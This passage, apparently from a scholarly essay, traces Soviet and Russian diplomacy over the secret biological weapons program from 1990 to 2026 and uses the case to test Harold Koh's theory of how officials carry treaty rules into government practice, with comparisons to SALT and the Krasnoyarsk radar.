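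The talking points also offered to let American specialists visit any biological facility named in the US memo, and to let American scientists work there before the end of the year. Moscow wanted a bilateral agreement on openness before the BWC's review conference in September 1991. It was also considering a law that would make it a crime to breach the treaty. The final version added joint research on defense against biological weapons.

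It is not clear who proposed the visits. It may have been the Foreign Ministry, which had suggested an exchange of information in January, or the program's managers, who had spent years preparing to fool inspectors and may have thought they were ready. The denial made the offer hard to avoid, because a government with nothing to hide has little reason to refuse visitors. The offer, which Shevardnadze delivered together with a lie, turned out to matter more than anything else the ministry did about biological weapons that year.

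Talking to the top leaders achieved less. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the program. Neither did. When Baker told Gorbachev in March 1991 that the program was colossal, Gorbachev asked, "Maybe all this is fantasy?" (Hoffman quotes the exchange in his slides.)

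### Inspectors reach the civilian institutes

It took months to arrange the visits. The two sides had to negotiate the size of the team, the length of each visit, the boundaries of each site and even vaccinations, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all the visits. The delay gave the Soviet side time to clean up the institutes and prepare cover stories.

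In January 1991 the British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes, at Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. At Obolensk their hosts kept them out of parts of the main research building, supposedly because of quarantine rules. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The visits made the team more suspicious.

The diplomats had got the team into the site, but Biopreparat's managers still controlled most of what it saw and heard. Even so, Kelly thinks the visits of these years confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places the teams saw, and that the process encouraged Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992. A conversation like the one at Koltsovo could not have happened through diplomatic notes, because every answer went through the program's own experts.

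Gorbachev's original invitation had asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to make visits of their own. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. It saw derelict equipment from before 1969 and claimed that the United States had mothballed its program rather than ended it. Kelly thinks the demand for reciprocity may have helped win over institute directors who were shocked at having to let foreigners in. The demand also widened the dispute from the Soviet program to the conduct of all three countries involved.

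### Yeltsin bans the program

Yeltsin's government knew more about the program from the start than Gorbachev's diplomats ever had. According to Leitenberg's slides, American officials gave Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, a CIA memorandum on the program at the end of 1991, and Yeltsin received a good report from one of his own deputies. In January 1992 Valentin Yevstigneyev and Yuri Kalinin, who had run the program's military and civilian halves, advised Yeltsin to continue it. Under American pressure he admitted its existence, and on April 11 he banned it by decree. In *Izvestia*, Viktor Litovkin's headline on the ban ended with the words "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", as translated in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

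Some months later, Russian diplomats confirmed in a declaration to the United Nations that offensive research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk, Koltsovo and elsewhere. According to Urban, they also maintained that all of it had stopped on the day of the decree. Leitenberg calls that year's declaration a debacle, and American officials have complained ever since that it was incomplete. But it went much further than what the ministry had been able to propose in January 1990, when it could not even suggest that Sverdlovsk was under investigation.

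The Defense Ministry publicly contradicted the president, its commander in chief, even after his decree. At the end of August 1992, more than four months later, its directorate for defense against biological, chemical and radiation weapons dismissed American and British suspicions as "absolute lies", the Los Angeles Times reported. In the same statement, made to *Izvestia*, the directorate said that all the work had ended in 1975. The president had already said that the program continued for years after that date.

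Information from another defector had prompted the new suspicions. On August 24, the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and Lawrence Eagleburger of the US State Department wrote privately to Kozyrev that parts of the program were continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". (The date is from Urban, who had a copy of the letter. Kelly dates their approach to August 22.)

Kozyrev's ministry could not find out whether they were right. Berdennikov, by then deputy foreign minister, admitted to Urban that the ministry did not really know what was going on in Biopreparat. He said, "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

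By Leitenberg's account, Berdennikov had received the first démarche in May 1990. He had known about the allegation for more than two and a half years, and his president had confirmed the program and banned it, yet he still had to rely on the word of the people who ran it. His answer is fairly believable because it was embarrassing to tell a foreign journalist that a state organization might be ignoring the president, although diplomats can find it convenient not to know.

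### The Trilateral Statement

American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow on September 10 and 11, 1992, and issued a joint statement on September 14. In it, Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled production lines, closed test facilities and dissolved the Defense Ministry department in charge. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with protection for commercial secrets. Leitenberg describes the statement as also committing Russia to open the Defense Ministry's sites. Kelly summarizes it as firmly promising access only to non-military sites, and access to military sites soon became the main subject of the talks. The diplomats had therefore left the hardest question for later, when the military would have more chances to obstruct them.

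The first test was an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, which senior Russian academics carried out on Yeltsin's orders in November 1992. American and British observers attended, and Kelly recalls that they asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong, which deeply frustrated the observers.

The foreign teams next visited Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and again Obolensk, in October 1993 and January 1994. The Russians defined the sites by legal ownership, which put neighboring buildings off limits unless the visitors gave up one of their four sites. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams still found evidence of activity since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. Ken Alibek had assured the diplomat Smidovich that the Omutninsk plant made pesticides.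 Smidovich had not believed him, but it took foreign inspectors to get an answer to his question.

Progress stopped there. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past programs. The Russians did not reciprocate, and the presentation they finally gave in October fell well short of what the others expected. According to the CISSM slides, by 1994 the Defense Ministry and the VPK were reversing everything the Foreign Ministry's negotiators agreed to. Russian negotiators insisted on settling a long list of rules and definitions before anyone could visit a military site, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas.

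Leitenberg gives no example of a concession that the military withdrew. His informants included former Foreign Ministry officials, who had reason to blame the generals. Kelly, who attended the meetings, writes of "Russia" or "the Russian side" and does not describe a split between ministries. Still, the results largely fit Leitenberg's account. Foreigners got into Biopreparat, and Western aid for converting its plants to civilian work later gave them regular access, but they got into none of the Defense Ministry's institutes. Some of the same people stayed in charge. Oleg Ignatiev, who had handled biological weapons at the VPK since the early 1980s, moved to Yeltsin's commission on the subject.

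Yeltsin could in principle have overruled the military. He complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was happening. Leitenberg concludes that Yeltsin was either never serious or completely incompetent. By 1996 Yeltsin no longer wanted to hear about the issue from President Clinton.

The West's commitment had also weakened. Kelly blames a lack of "collective resolve" and notes that biological weapons had to compete with other Russian issues that were easier to settle. In April 1996 Yevgeny Primakov, the new Russian foreign minister, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, about the process. Christopher never answered, and the process ended.

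In February 1994, as part of the return visits, a Russian team went to two plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the team in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly writes that the industry's anger over the visits contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol for the BWC.

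### Where things stand in 2026

Russia's official position has moved back toward the Soviet one. According to Zilinskas, after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials again claimed that the Soviet program had been purely defensive and had broken no law. In April 2024 the website Embassy Life carried a Russian statement that the country "consistently implements all [the BWC's] provisions", along with complaints about American-backed laboratories near Russia's borders. In May 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative in Geneva, accused Germany of running a military biological program in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure to submit its yearly declaration in 2026 as grounds for suspicion. A missing declaration is weak evidence of a weapons program, though Western governments have made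 similar complaints about Russia's paperwork.

In its latest compliance report, from April 2025, the U.S. State Department (2025) concludes that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program and is violating Articles I and II of the treaty. It describes the Soviet program as "absorbed, not dismantled". Its reasons include the expensive renovation of the old virus weapons institute at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, and Russia's yearly declarations that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. The department also says Russia has never disclosed any Defense Ministry sites in these declarations. If so, they are less informative than the Soviet declaration of 1987, which at least listed the institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk.

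The published evidence is stronger on Russian secrecy than on the existence of weapons. A renovated institute could be working on defense, and the department may have better evidence that it keeps classified. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists quotes them as saying that nobody outside knows what the three military institutes have been doing since 1992, so "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared". In 1990 Shevardnadze offered Baker a law to punish people who broke the treaty, but American officials now complain about a law that punishes people who disclose what the Soviet program did.

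The two governments have also stopped discussing the subject, and the State Department reports no talks with Russia about it in 2024. It is unclear whether the Russian diplomats who now defend their country's record know what happens at Sergiyev Posad, just as it was unclear what Viktor Komplektov knew in 1980.

The BWC still has no verification system. Members negotiated a protocol from 1995 until the United States rejected it in July 2001. That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to end, the American delegation offered to accept annual meetings if the others formally ended the negotiations. The conference broke up in disarray. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, finds it convincing that the US Defense Department had insisted on the condition.

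Members have since met regularly without agreeing on inspections. According to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), they decided to meet for three days each year from 2023 to 2026. More of them now submit declarations (over 110 of 186 in 2024), but nobody has to check them.

To avoid the old disputes, the International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends a dedicated body that would grade each member's compliance on a scale, hear appeals, and combine remote monitoring with limited visits. This could make it harder for a government to file the same empty declaration every year. But the body would still need Russia's permission to enter the three military institutes, and without it the inspectors would have little to assess except satellite images and whatever Moscow chose to declare.

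## What does the case show about officials as carriers of treaty rules?

Soviet diplomats could not apply the BWC to a program that nobody had told them about, and when the most senior of them learned of it, they helped to deny it. Both facts bear on Harold Koh's influential theory of why states obey international law, which relies heavily on officials to turn treaties into everyday government practice. Koh, a Yale law professor, developed the theory in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) and *Bringing International Law Home* (1998), and restated its main points in a lecture, *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999).

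### How a treaty becomes a habit

Koh begins by distinguishing the ways conduct can match a rule. Nearly everyone in England drives on the left. For one driver this might be coincidence, but not for millions. It might be conformity, if drivers follow the rule when it suits them and ignore it on an empty road. It might be compliance, if they want to avoid fines and collisions, like a speeding driver who slows down on seeing a police car. Koh reserves "obedience" for people who have made the rule their own and would follow it with nobody watching.

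States move toward obeying an international rule by repeating three steps. First, another government, a campaign group or a private citizen engages the state over its conduct. Next, a court, treaty meeting or other body with the authority to declare the law interprets the rule. Finally, the state builds that interpretation into its own law, procedures and habits, a step called norm internalization. In *Why Transnational Law Matters* (2006), Koh compares this last step to downloading law from the international level to the national one.

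Private campaigners often start the cycle, but officials have to finish it. Koh describes government lawyers who take on a formal duty to check policies against international law, and agencies that write the rule into their standard procedures. Eventually, a breach conflicts so badly with the state's other commitments that its own departments may press their leaders to stop.

He gives an example from the US Coast Guard. In 1988 the United States extended its territorial sea from three miles to twelve. In 1992 it was sending back Haitian refugees caught on the high seas, while those who reached territorial waters could have their cases heard in the United States. That November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and began planning to return its passengers to Haiti. Someone then showed a Justice Department official a 1988 legal opinion on the new limit. The Coast Guard consulted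 the State and Justice Departments and brought the boat ashore.

### Two rival explanations

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties, while admitting that nobody could prove this statistically. They give three reasons: reopening a settled decision takes time that officials don't have, the treaty already reflects much of what each state wanted, and officials feel bound by law. When a state falls short, they look first for causes other than bad faith. The treaty's wording may be unclear, the government may lack the means to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes the treaty requires may take years.

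This is a poor description of the Soviet decision. The BWC's wording leaves room for argument about early research, but not about a stockpile of germ weapons. Moscow also had the means to comply. Chayes and Chayes themselves point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Any state can likewise refrain from building weapons plants.

In "On Compliance", published in spring 1993, Abram and Antonia Chayes accepted that governments sometimes break a treaty on purpose, but thought it rare. Of the violations that Washington accused the Soviet Union of every year, they considered only the radar near Krasnoyarsk beyond reasonable dispute. Yeltsin had admitted to the biological program a year earlier, but they were relying on a 1988 study, written when a careful outsider could have doubted the biological charge. That doubt came from the program's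 success in hiding evidence and had little to do with the wording of the treaty.

Their explanation fits 1992 better than 1972. By then Yeltsin had banned the program and could not find out whether his officials were obeying him, which looks like a government without the means to keep its promise. (Leitenberg thinks it possible that Yeltsin was never serious, in which case even this does not fit.)

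Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this the managerial school, because it treats a lapse as a problem to manage rather than an offense to punish. They accept that states keep most of their treaties but question what that record shows, and illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member's district has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and at fifteen in a district that has made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States may likewise have a good record because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

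Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need heavier penalties, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two states each start with a tariff of 100 percent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating when the cut is more than about 37 percent.

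By this measure, the BWC required very different changes from its two main sponsors. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so it had almost nothing left to change. The Soviet Union was starting an enormous expansion of its program and would have had to give all of it up. The only formal penalty for a violation was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. In the tariff example, the victim retaliates by going back to its old behavior, but that threat was weak here because the United States had shown no wish to have biological weapons again.

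Informal penalties can also work. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai cites a finding by Downs and colleagues that some Soviet-American arms agreements held without enforcement clauses, partly because each side expected a dramatic breach to bring a response. A government has less reason to expect a response to a breach that nobody else can see.

So the enforcement view predicts the Soviet breach better than its rivals do, but it explains less well why anyone wanted the program. The tariff model treats each state as a single player weighing its own gains. Yet it is much easier to see what Ovchinnikov and Smirnov gained from the program than what the Soviet Union gained from secret weapons that could not deter anyone and could barely reach American territory.

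### Which conditions were missing, and when

Norm carriers are officials, such as diplomats and government lawyers, who bring a treaty's rules into their government's decisions. Koh does not list the conditions they need to succeed, but the Coast Guard episode suggests four. The lawyers had a stake in compliance, because their job was to keep the government within its own rules. They knew what was happening, because they heard about the boat before it left for Haiti. They had standing to object, and the Coast Guard consulted them. Ignoring them would also have had consequences, because the twelve-mile limit had become part of the Coast Guard's binding procedures.

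The argument that norm carriers can hold a state to a treaty depends on all four premises. The table applies them to the Soviet and Russian foreign ministries.

| Date | Stake in compliance | Sight of the program | Standing to object | Cost of ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1975 | Some, as the treaty's negotiators | None known, except perhaps Gromyko's | None over weapons | None |
| March 1980 | Mostly in the appearance of compliance | None known | None evident; the ministry spoke under instruction | None |
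| 1987–1989 | Yes, in further arms agreements | Suspicion only | Could question the program's answers but not check them | Very low |
| January 1990 | Yes, though mixed with damage control | Partial | Disputed | None; the ministry withdrew its draft |
| May–August 1990 | Weaker than the stake in denial | Enough to recognize a breach | Yes, through Shevardnadze | Never tested |
| 1992–1994 | Yes | Poor, and mostly through foreign inspectors | Yes, with a presidential decree behind them | Some for Biopreparat, little for the military |

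The most obvious failure is that Soviet diplomats could not see the weapons program from the signing of the treaty until 1990. Secrecy does not always keep the facts from the people who review compliance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration was developing space-based missile defenses, and Congress insisted that the tests respect the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty limiting such defenses. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the program, to review each proposed test. The unit's rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer saw them, but its members knew what they were reviewing. The Soviet Inter-Agency Commission also reviewed treaty questions about secret work, but its chairman did not have the facts.

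The premise that officials have a stake in the treaty working also failed, though less obviously. Chayes and Chayes argue that people who negotiate a treaty often have to live with it afterwards, so they have a reason to want it to work. They quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who said that early meetings on the world trade rules were like reunions of the people who had drafted them. Any violation would have embarrassed these officials personally.

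Soviet diplomats had the same reason to feel embarrassed by a violation, but only if other governments could prove it. After the Soviet statement of June 1975, a diplomat could protect his reputation by keeping the denials believable, which was part of his job. Getting the program closed would also have protected it, but that was far beyond his power. Each new denial gave him more reason to want the Soviet Union to appear compliant.

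One of the ministry's deputy ministers chaired the commission, but the ministry had little power in practice. Its officials could only argue over the wording of answers, and in January 1990 even that drew complaints.

Whether ignoring an informed minister would have had serious consequences is unknown, because Shevardnadze is not known to have forced the issue. He was able to attract attention. When he resigned publicly in December 1990, warning that a dictatorship was coming, the news went around the world. But he never made that kind of public protest over the biological program. The record for those months shows him joining in the denial rather than standing up for the treaty and being overruled by the military.

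After Yeltsin's decree, the two halves of the program had different incentives to listen to the Foreign Ministry. Biopreparat's institutes needed new work and could hope for Western money. The Defense Ministry publicly contradicted the president, and there is no record that it was penalized for this.

### Was the Soviet Union a fair test?

A defender of the theory can object that most of Koh's process was missing in the Soviet case. Koh and his students went to court in the early 1990s to stop the United States from returning Haitian refugees, and lost in the Supreme Court. International bodies then condemned the policy, members of Congress tried to overturn the ruling, and Black politicians and campaigners kept pressing the government until it changed course in 1994. No Soviet citizen could have sued the 15th Directorate, and no legislator could have asked about it. The Soviet diplomats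 were working without the courts, campaigners and free press that the process also needed in Koh's examples.

The interpretation step was also missing, because nobody was in a position to say what the rule required in this case. The BWC created no court or agency to decide whether a member was in breach, and Western governments never took the Sverdlovsk case to the Security Council. There was a great deal of interaction, in Koh's terms, but for years it consisted of accusations and denials.

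The objection is strong, but it means the theory covers fewer states than Koh would like. He rejects the idea that only liberal democracies take international law seriously, and notes that even Libya carefully followed the rules on letters of credit, a form of bank guarantee used in trade. He thinks the density of a state's legal dealings with others matters more than whether it is a democracy.

The Soviet Union had fairly frequent legal dealings over the BWC. It helped write the treaty, kept its official text, attended the review conferences, submitted declarations, and by 1989 was answering American complaints almost monthly. Nearly all of this went through the Foreign Ministry. The officers who ran the weapons institutes had practically no such dealings, and dealt with the treaty mainly by preparing cover stories. Koh's idea could still hold if one counted legal dealings by agency rather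 than for the whole state. It would then also be a better guide to democracies, where a defense laboratory may be just as far from the diplomats.

A second reply is that the ministry proposed more openness in January 1990 without courts or campaigners behind it. This may be the best evidence that norm carriers existed even in the Soviet state. But the proposal came after Pasechnik's defection, so its drafters may only have wanted a better cover story. A proposal from before the defection would be easier to interpret, but none has come to light.

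The third reply concerns the deliberations of 1986, when the prospect of inspections under a chemical weapons treaty led Soviet leaders to order the destruction of their biological stocks. This could support Koh, who lists links between different areas of law among the forces that push states toward compliance. The chemical treaty put pressure on a program it did not cover, just as the twelve-mile limit became relevant to refugees once a boat entered it.

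Someone who puts more faith in verification would answer that the leaders, like Koh's speeding driver, were afraid of getting caught, since they eventually gave up the stocks but kept the research, which was easier to hide.

Still, the leadership would have had no inspectors to fear if diplomats had not been negotiating the chemical treaty. The episode therefore suggests that verification moved the leadership, and that diplomacy was the way to get verification. It gives little support to the idea that Soviet officials gradually absorbed the BWC's rules.

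### Scientists as another route

People outside the ministry could also bring treaty rules to Soviet leaders. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that American and Soviet scientists, who met through groups such as Pugwash, worked with reformers inside the Soviet system and influenced Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defense and conventional forces.

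In an earlier article, *The Paradox of State Strength* (1995), Evangelista explains how such a closed state could still respond to outsiders. Very few people could get an idea to a Soviet leader, but if the leader adopted it, it became policy, because hardly anyone lower down could block it. As the state loosened under Gorbachev, more people could reach the leadership, but its orders had less effect.

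Both halves of this argument fit the biological program, but in ways that would discourage reformers. Ovchinnikov, a scientist, used his rare access to the leadership to start the expansion. By the time Soviet leaders wanted to cut the program back, the military could delay their orders for years.

The scientific contacts that Evangelista describes also worked badly in biology. Soviet physicists could discuss a test ban with Americans because nobody denied that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. Soviet biologists who knew about the weapons program had signed a pledge not to mention it, and the rest had nothing to tell. When Soviet doctors gave Matthew Meselson the tainted-meat story in 1986, his standing as an independent scientist made it more credible in Washington.

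The same contacts eventually helped Meselson's team prove the leak, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Yeltsin had blamed the military.

### Following the forms of a treaty

In *How to Influence States*, Goodman and Jinks (2004) add acculturation to the ways law can change a state's behavior. A government may adopt a rule because other governments have and it feels pressure to fit in, even if nobody has threatened or convinced it. Their *International Law and State Socialization* (2005) criticizes the common assumption that a treaty must either coerce or persuade.

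A government that only wants to fit in may adopt the visible forms of a rule without following it in practice, which scholars call decoupling. In *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (2008), Goodman and Jinks address the objection that acculturation might make such non-compliance permanent.

The Soviet Union took part in nearly every formal procedure the BWC offered, from review conferences to yearly declarations. Decoupling, the gap between formal commitments and actual practice, often results from neglect, as when a poor state ratifies a convention and never pays for the inspectors or clinics it requires. Soviet decoupling took money and staff, including Biopreparat's task force on cover stories for inspectors. The commission's regular work was to keep the official record and the real program from contradicting each other.

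More paperwork would probably not have closed a gap that officials were working to maintain. But the 1987 declaration gave foreigners something specific to ask about. When Washington asked about the Sverdlovsk site, Smidovich had to find out where a military institute was, though the question did not expose the program.

Monica Hakimi, in a review of Koh's work, calls his theory foundational but thinks the debate around it is too narrow, because most scholars judge international law only by whether it produces the results it prescribes. By that standard the BWC failed completely in the Soviet Union for at least seventeen years, but it still affected how other governments could respond. In 1990 the British and American ambassadors could protest that the Soviet Union had broken a promise, whereas without the treaty they could only have complained that a rival was arming itself.

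### What one extreme case can prove

Koh concedes that his process works only sporadically and has had "spectacular failures", including Rwanda and Bosnia, so a single failure like the Soviet program does not refute him.

The case shows that having informed diplomats is not enough. Senior Soviet diplomats knew the facts about both the Krasnoyarsk radar and the biological program, and still supported a false account of each.

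The case offers much weaker evidence that informing diplomats is necessary. The best argument is a logical one, that nobody can object to a plan they have never heard of. The history adds an example of how long a state can keep its diplomats uninformed, even when foreign governments are sending them the names of the sites. But it also shows that a state can reduce its violations a little without help from informed diplomats, as the Politburo did when it began to worry about inspectors.

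One case also cannot show which of the missing conditions mattered most. From 1975 until at least the late 1980s, the diplomats could not see the program and lacked effective standing, and the program faced no consequences for ignoring them. If the Foreign Ministry had been fully briefed in 1980 and nothing else had changed, it might have protested, or it might have lied more skillfully. The Krasnoyarsk affair makes lying seem somewhat more likely.

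The Soviet Union was also about the hardest place for norm carriers to succeed, so their failure there is weak evidence about easier places. Their partial successes may be more informative. Russia had almost no tradition of independent courts or open government, yet in 1992 its diplomats signed an agreement that let foreigners into secret weapons institutes. The agreement took a defector, two foreign governments and a new president, but a ministry with nothing to contribute could hardly have negotiated it.

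Histories of secret programs have a selection problem like the one Downs and colleagues describe for treaties. Historians know about Biopreparat because it grew to tens of thousands of people and some of them defected. If a government lawyer stopped a forbidden program at the planning stage, the only trace may be a memo in a closed archive.

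## Have other secret weapons programs bypassed diplomats?

Secrecy has kept treaty officials uninformed about other weapons, in the Soviet Union and elsewhere, but no known case matches Biopreparat in both size and duration. Soviet negotiators bargained over nuclear weapons whose Russian names they did not know. The CIA kept a toxin for five years after President Nixon renounced such weapons, and South Africa's army hid a chemical and biological program behind private companies. But in at least one of the other Soviet cases, senior diplomats knew the facts and defended the violation anyway.

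### Weapons the diplomats could not name

The U.S.-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the same month Nixon renounced biological weapons. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister for a decade, led the Soviet delegation. At one formal session he became confused about whether the American Minuteman missile was larger than the Soviet SS-9, which was in fact several times the Minuteman's size. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, broke protocol to correct him.

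Ogarkov then urged a ranking American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues." *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) recounts the episode, which reached print through the American side. Ogarkov may have wanted to spare his chief another embarrassment as well as to protect secrets. But he evidently thought it normal for the delegations to discuss Soviet missiles without the head of the Soviet delegation being told about them.

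Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, described the same ignorance at a May 1994 conference of former Soviet and American officials in the US state of Georgia. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) gives the transcript. Dobrynin said that no Soviet diplomat, including the top ambassadors, knew the country's military doctrine, except that it was always "defensive". American negotiators wanted to talk about who might strike first and why, but he said the Foreign Ministry had not spent five minutes on such questions, and what its people knew about nuclear war came from American sources.

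Dobrynin also claimed that the Soviet side never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear arms, and only accepted or adjusted the numbers the Americans supplied. He exaggerated, since the SALT II treaty of 1979 came with a statement of each side's totals, but his account is probably roughly right for most of the earlier bargaining.

In a passage from the conference's second day, posted by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin said he had used NATO's name for the Backfire bomber in his own telegrams to Moscow because the Russian one was secret. He had seen the aircraft only in a photograph in an American magazine. He asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to let the negotiators visit a factory or an airfield, and was told it was impossible.

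This ignorance weakened the diplomats in arguments at home. If a general said that one missile should count as equal to another, Dobrynin had no basis for disagreeing. The ignorance also made Soviet diplomacy rigid. Moscow might forbid Dobrynin to compromise on a point but not tell him what it really wanted, so he kept giving the same answers to the same questions.

Dobrynin was entertaining a friendly audience, and a retired diplomat has good reason to claim ignorance. But he was agreeing with two Soviet generals at the same table, who had described a closed society in which few people knew the whole picture. He also made himself look better informed by admitting that friends in the KGB and the General Staff told him things piece by piece, on condition that he did not name them.

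American leaders also bypassed their own chief diplomat. In February 1972 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, met Dobrynin before the ambassador was due to see William Rogers, the secretary of state. Kissinger told him what Rogers did and did not know about US-Soviet relations. Dobrynin called this a "unique situation" in his report to Moscow, which the National Security Archive has published. The exclusion was just as deliberate, but the parallel is limited because Rogers was kept from knowing about secret diplomacy rather than a weapons program.

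### The Group of Five

Soviet diplomats nevertheless had a regular place in nuclear decisions, because the Foreign Ministry belonged to the Five, the working group that served the Politburo's Big Five commission. The Politburo set up the commission in 1969 to supervise the arms talks. Savel'yev and Detinov, who took part in the process until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, describe both bodies in *The Big Five* (1995).

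The ministry was a member of the commission, but not on equal terms with the military. According to Dobrynin, Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat who took part, knew "a little bit more" than his colleagues but was still in a weak position. When Dobrynin attended such discussions as a party secretary, the military impressed on everyone that it had all the knowledge. The civilians' job was to say what kind of relations they wanted with Washington. Even so, Dobrynin thought the commission "did a great service to us".

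Surviving papers document this access. Porfirenko's catalogue of Vitaly Katayev's archive lists Foreign Ministry suggestions alongside Central Committee directives in the file of instructions for the nuclear and space talks of May 1989. In April 1991, Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov and General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, both signed an attachment to the negotiators' directives. But Hoffman documents that in January 1990 Karpov had been unable to get even a modest draft on biological weapons past the Defense Ministry.

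Soviet diplomats needed to know more about nuclear weapons than about biological ones. Nuclear weapons were legal, and to negotiate limits on them the diplomats needed a Soviet position on numbers and types, so someone had to tell them enough to argue it. After 1972, they could defend the Soviet record on biological weapons with a denial, which required no facts. They could also learn about Soviet missiles from the American delegation, because the Americans counted silos and bombers by satellite. American notes about biological weapons named places but could not show what went on inside them.

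Diplomats could also lose this access. CNA (2024), an American research organization, treats the two bodies as a model of a "fully engaged interagency process" and finds nothing comparable for arms control in Russia today. It adds that the military's influence depends partly on how far it can monopolize information. *Who is in Charge?* (2002) describes an earlier stage of the decline, when the Foreign Ministry was almost completely excluded from the debate over Russia's strategic nuclear forces. Nobody in that debate considered what the new forces would mean for arms control, and the resulting plan left Russian negotiators without leverage. The ministry tried to regain influence at home by campaigning against American missile defenses.

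Leaving the diplomats out also hurt the military. The biological program had no similar problem, because its managers wanted nothing from a negotiation.

### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors, which the treaty strictly limited, toward incoming warheads. Soviet planners later found a gap in their radar coverage to the northeast. A lawful site such as Norilsk, in the Arctic, had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so they built the radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inland.

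Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes Savel'yev and Detinov on the decision to build the Krasnoyarsk radar inland. After much internal debate, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff secured the choice of the inland site, mainly because it was cheaper. Savel'yev and Detinov say nobody imagined the political trouble that would follow. The cover story, that the radar tracked objects in space, was not entirely false. It is unclear whether any diplomat took part in the debate over the site.

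American satellites found the radar in 1983. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a 1985 press report, described a building 479 feet long, more than 450 miles from the nearest border, and pointed northeast across Siberia. By then the Reagan administration had judged it "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM treaty, and many in Washington went further and took it as a sign of a nationwide missile defense. In June 1986 CIA analysts correctly concluded that the radar was for early warning and that its builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) notes that the analysts' report stayed secret until 2000.

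The diplomats' position changed once Eduard Shevardnadze joined the discussion. In an internal document from December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, Katayev admitted that the radar was a breach because its antenna faced inward over Soviet territory. Shevardnadze and Dobrynin, by then a party secretary, both signed the Big Five's memo on the radar in November 1987.

The memo appears in full in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. Its signatories suggested that both sides mothball their disputed radars, the Soviet one at Krasnoyarsk and the American ones in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. The signatories dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased, which comes close to conceding the one about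 Krasnoyarsk.

In July 1988 Karpov made the ten-year offer in public and promised to dismantle the radar "in a verifiable way", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington rejected the conditions. Talks in Geneva broke up later that summer, and the American side declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the newspaper's *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In September 1989 Shevardnadze told Baker that Moscow would tear down the radar.

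In October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" and compared its size to that of the Egyptian pyramids. He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Hoffman calls this excuse dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the memo two years earlier. The memo does not prove that he knew the radar's whole history, but he clearly knew enough to ask questions. Secrecy may have kept the ministry out of the original decision, but it cannot explain what the foreign minister said during at least the last two years of the dispute.

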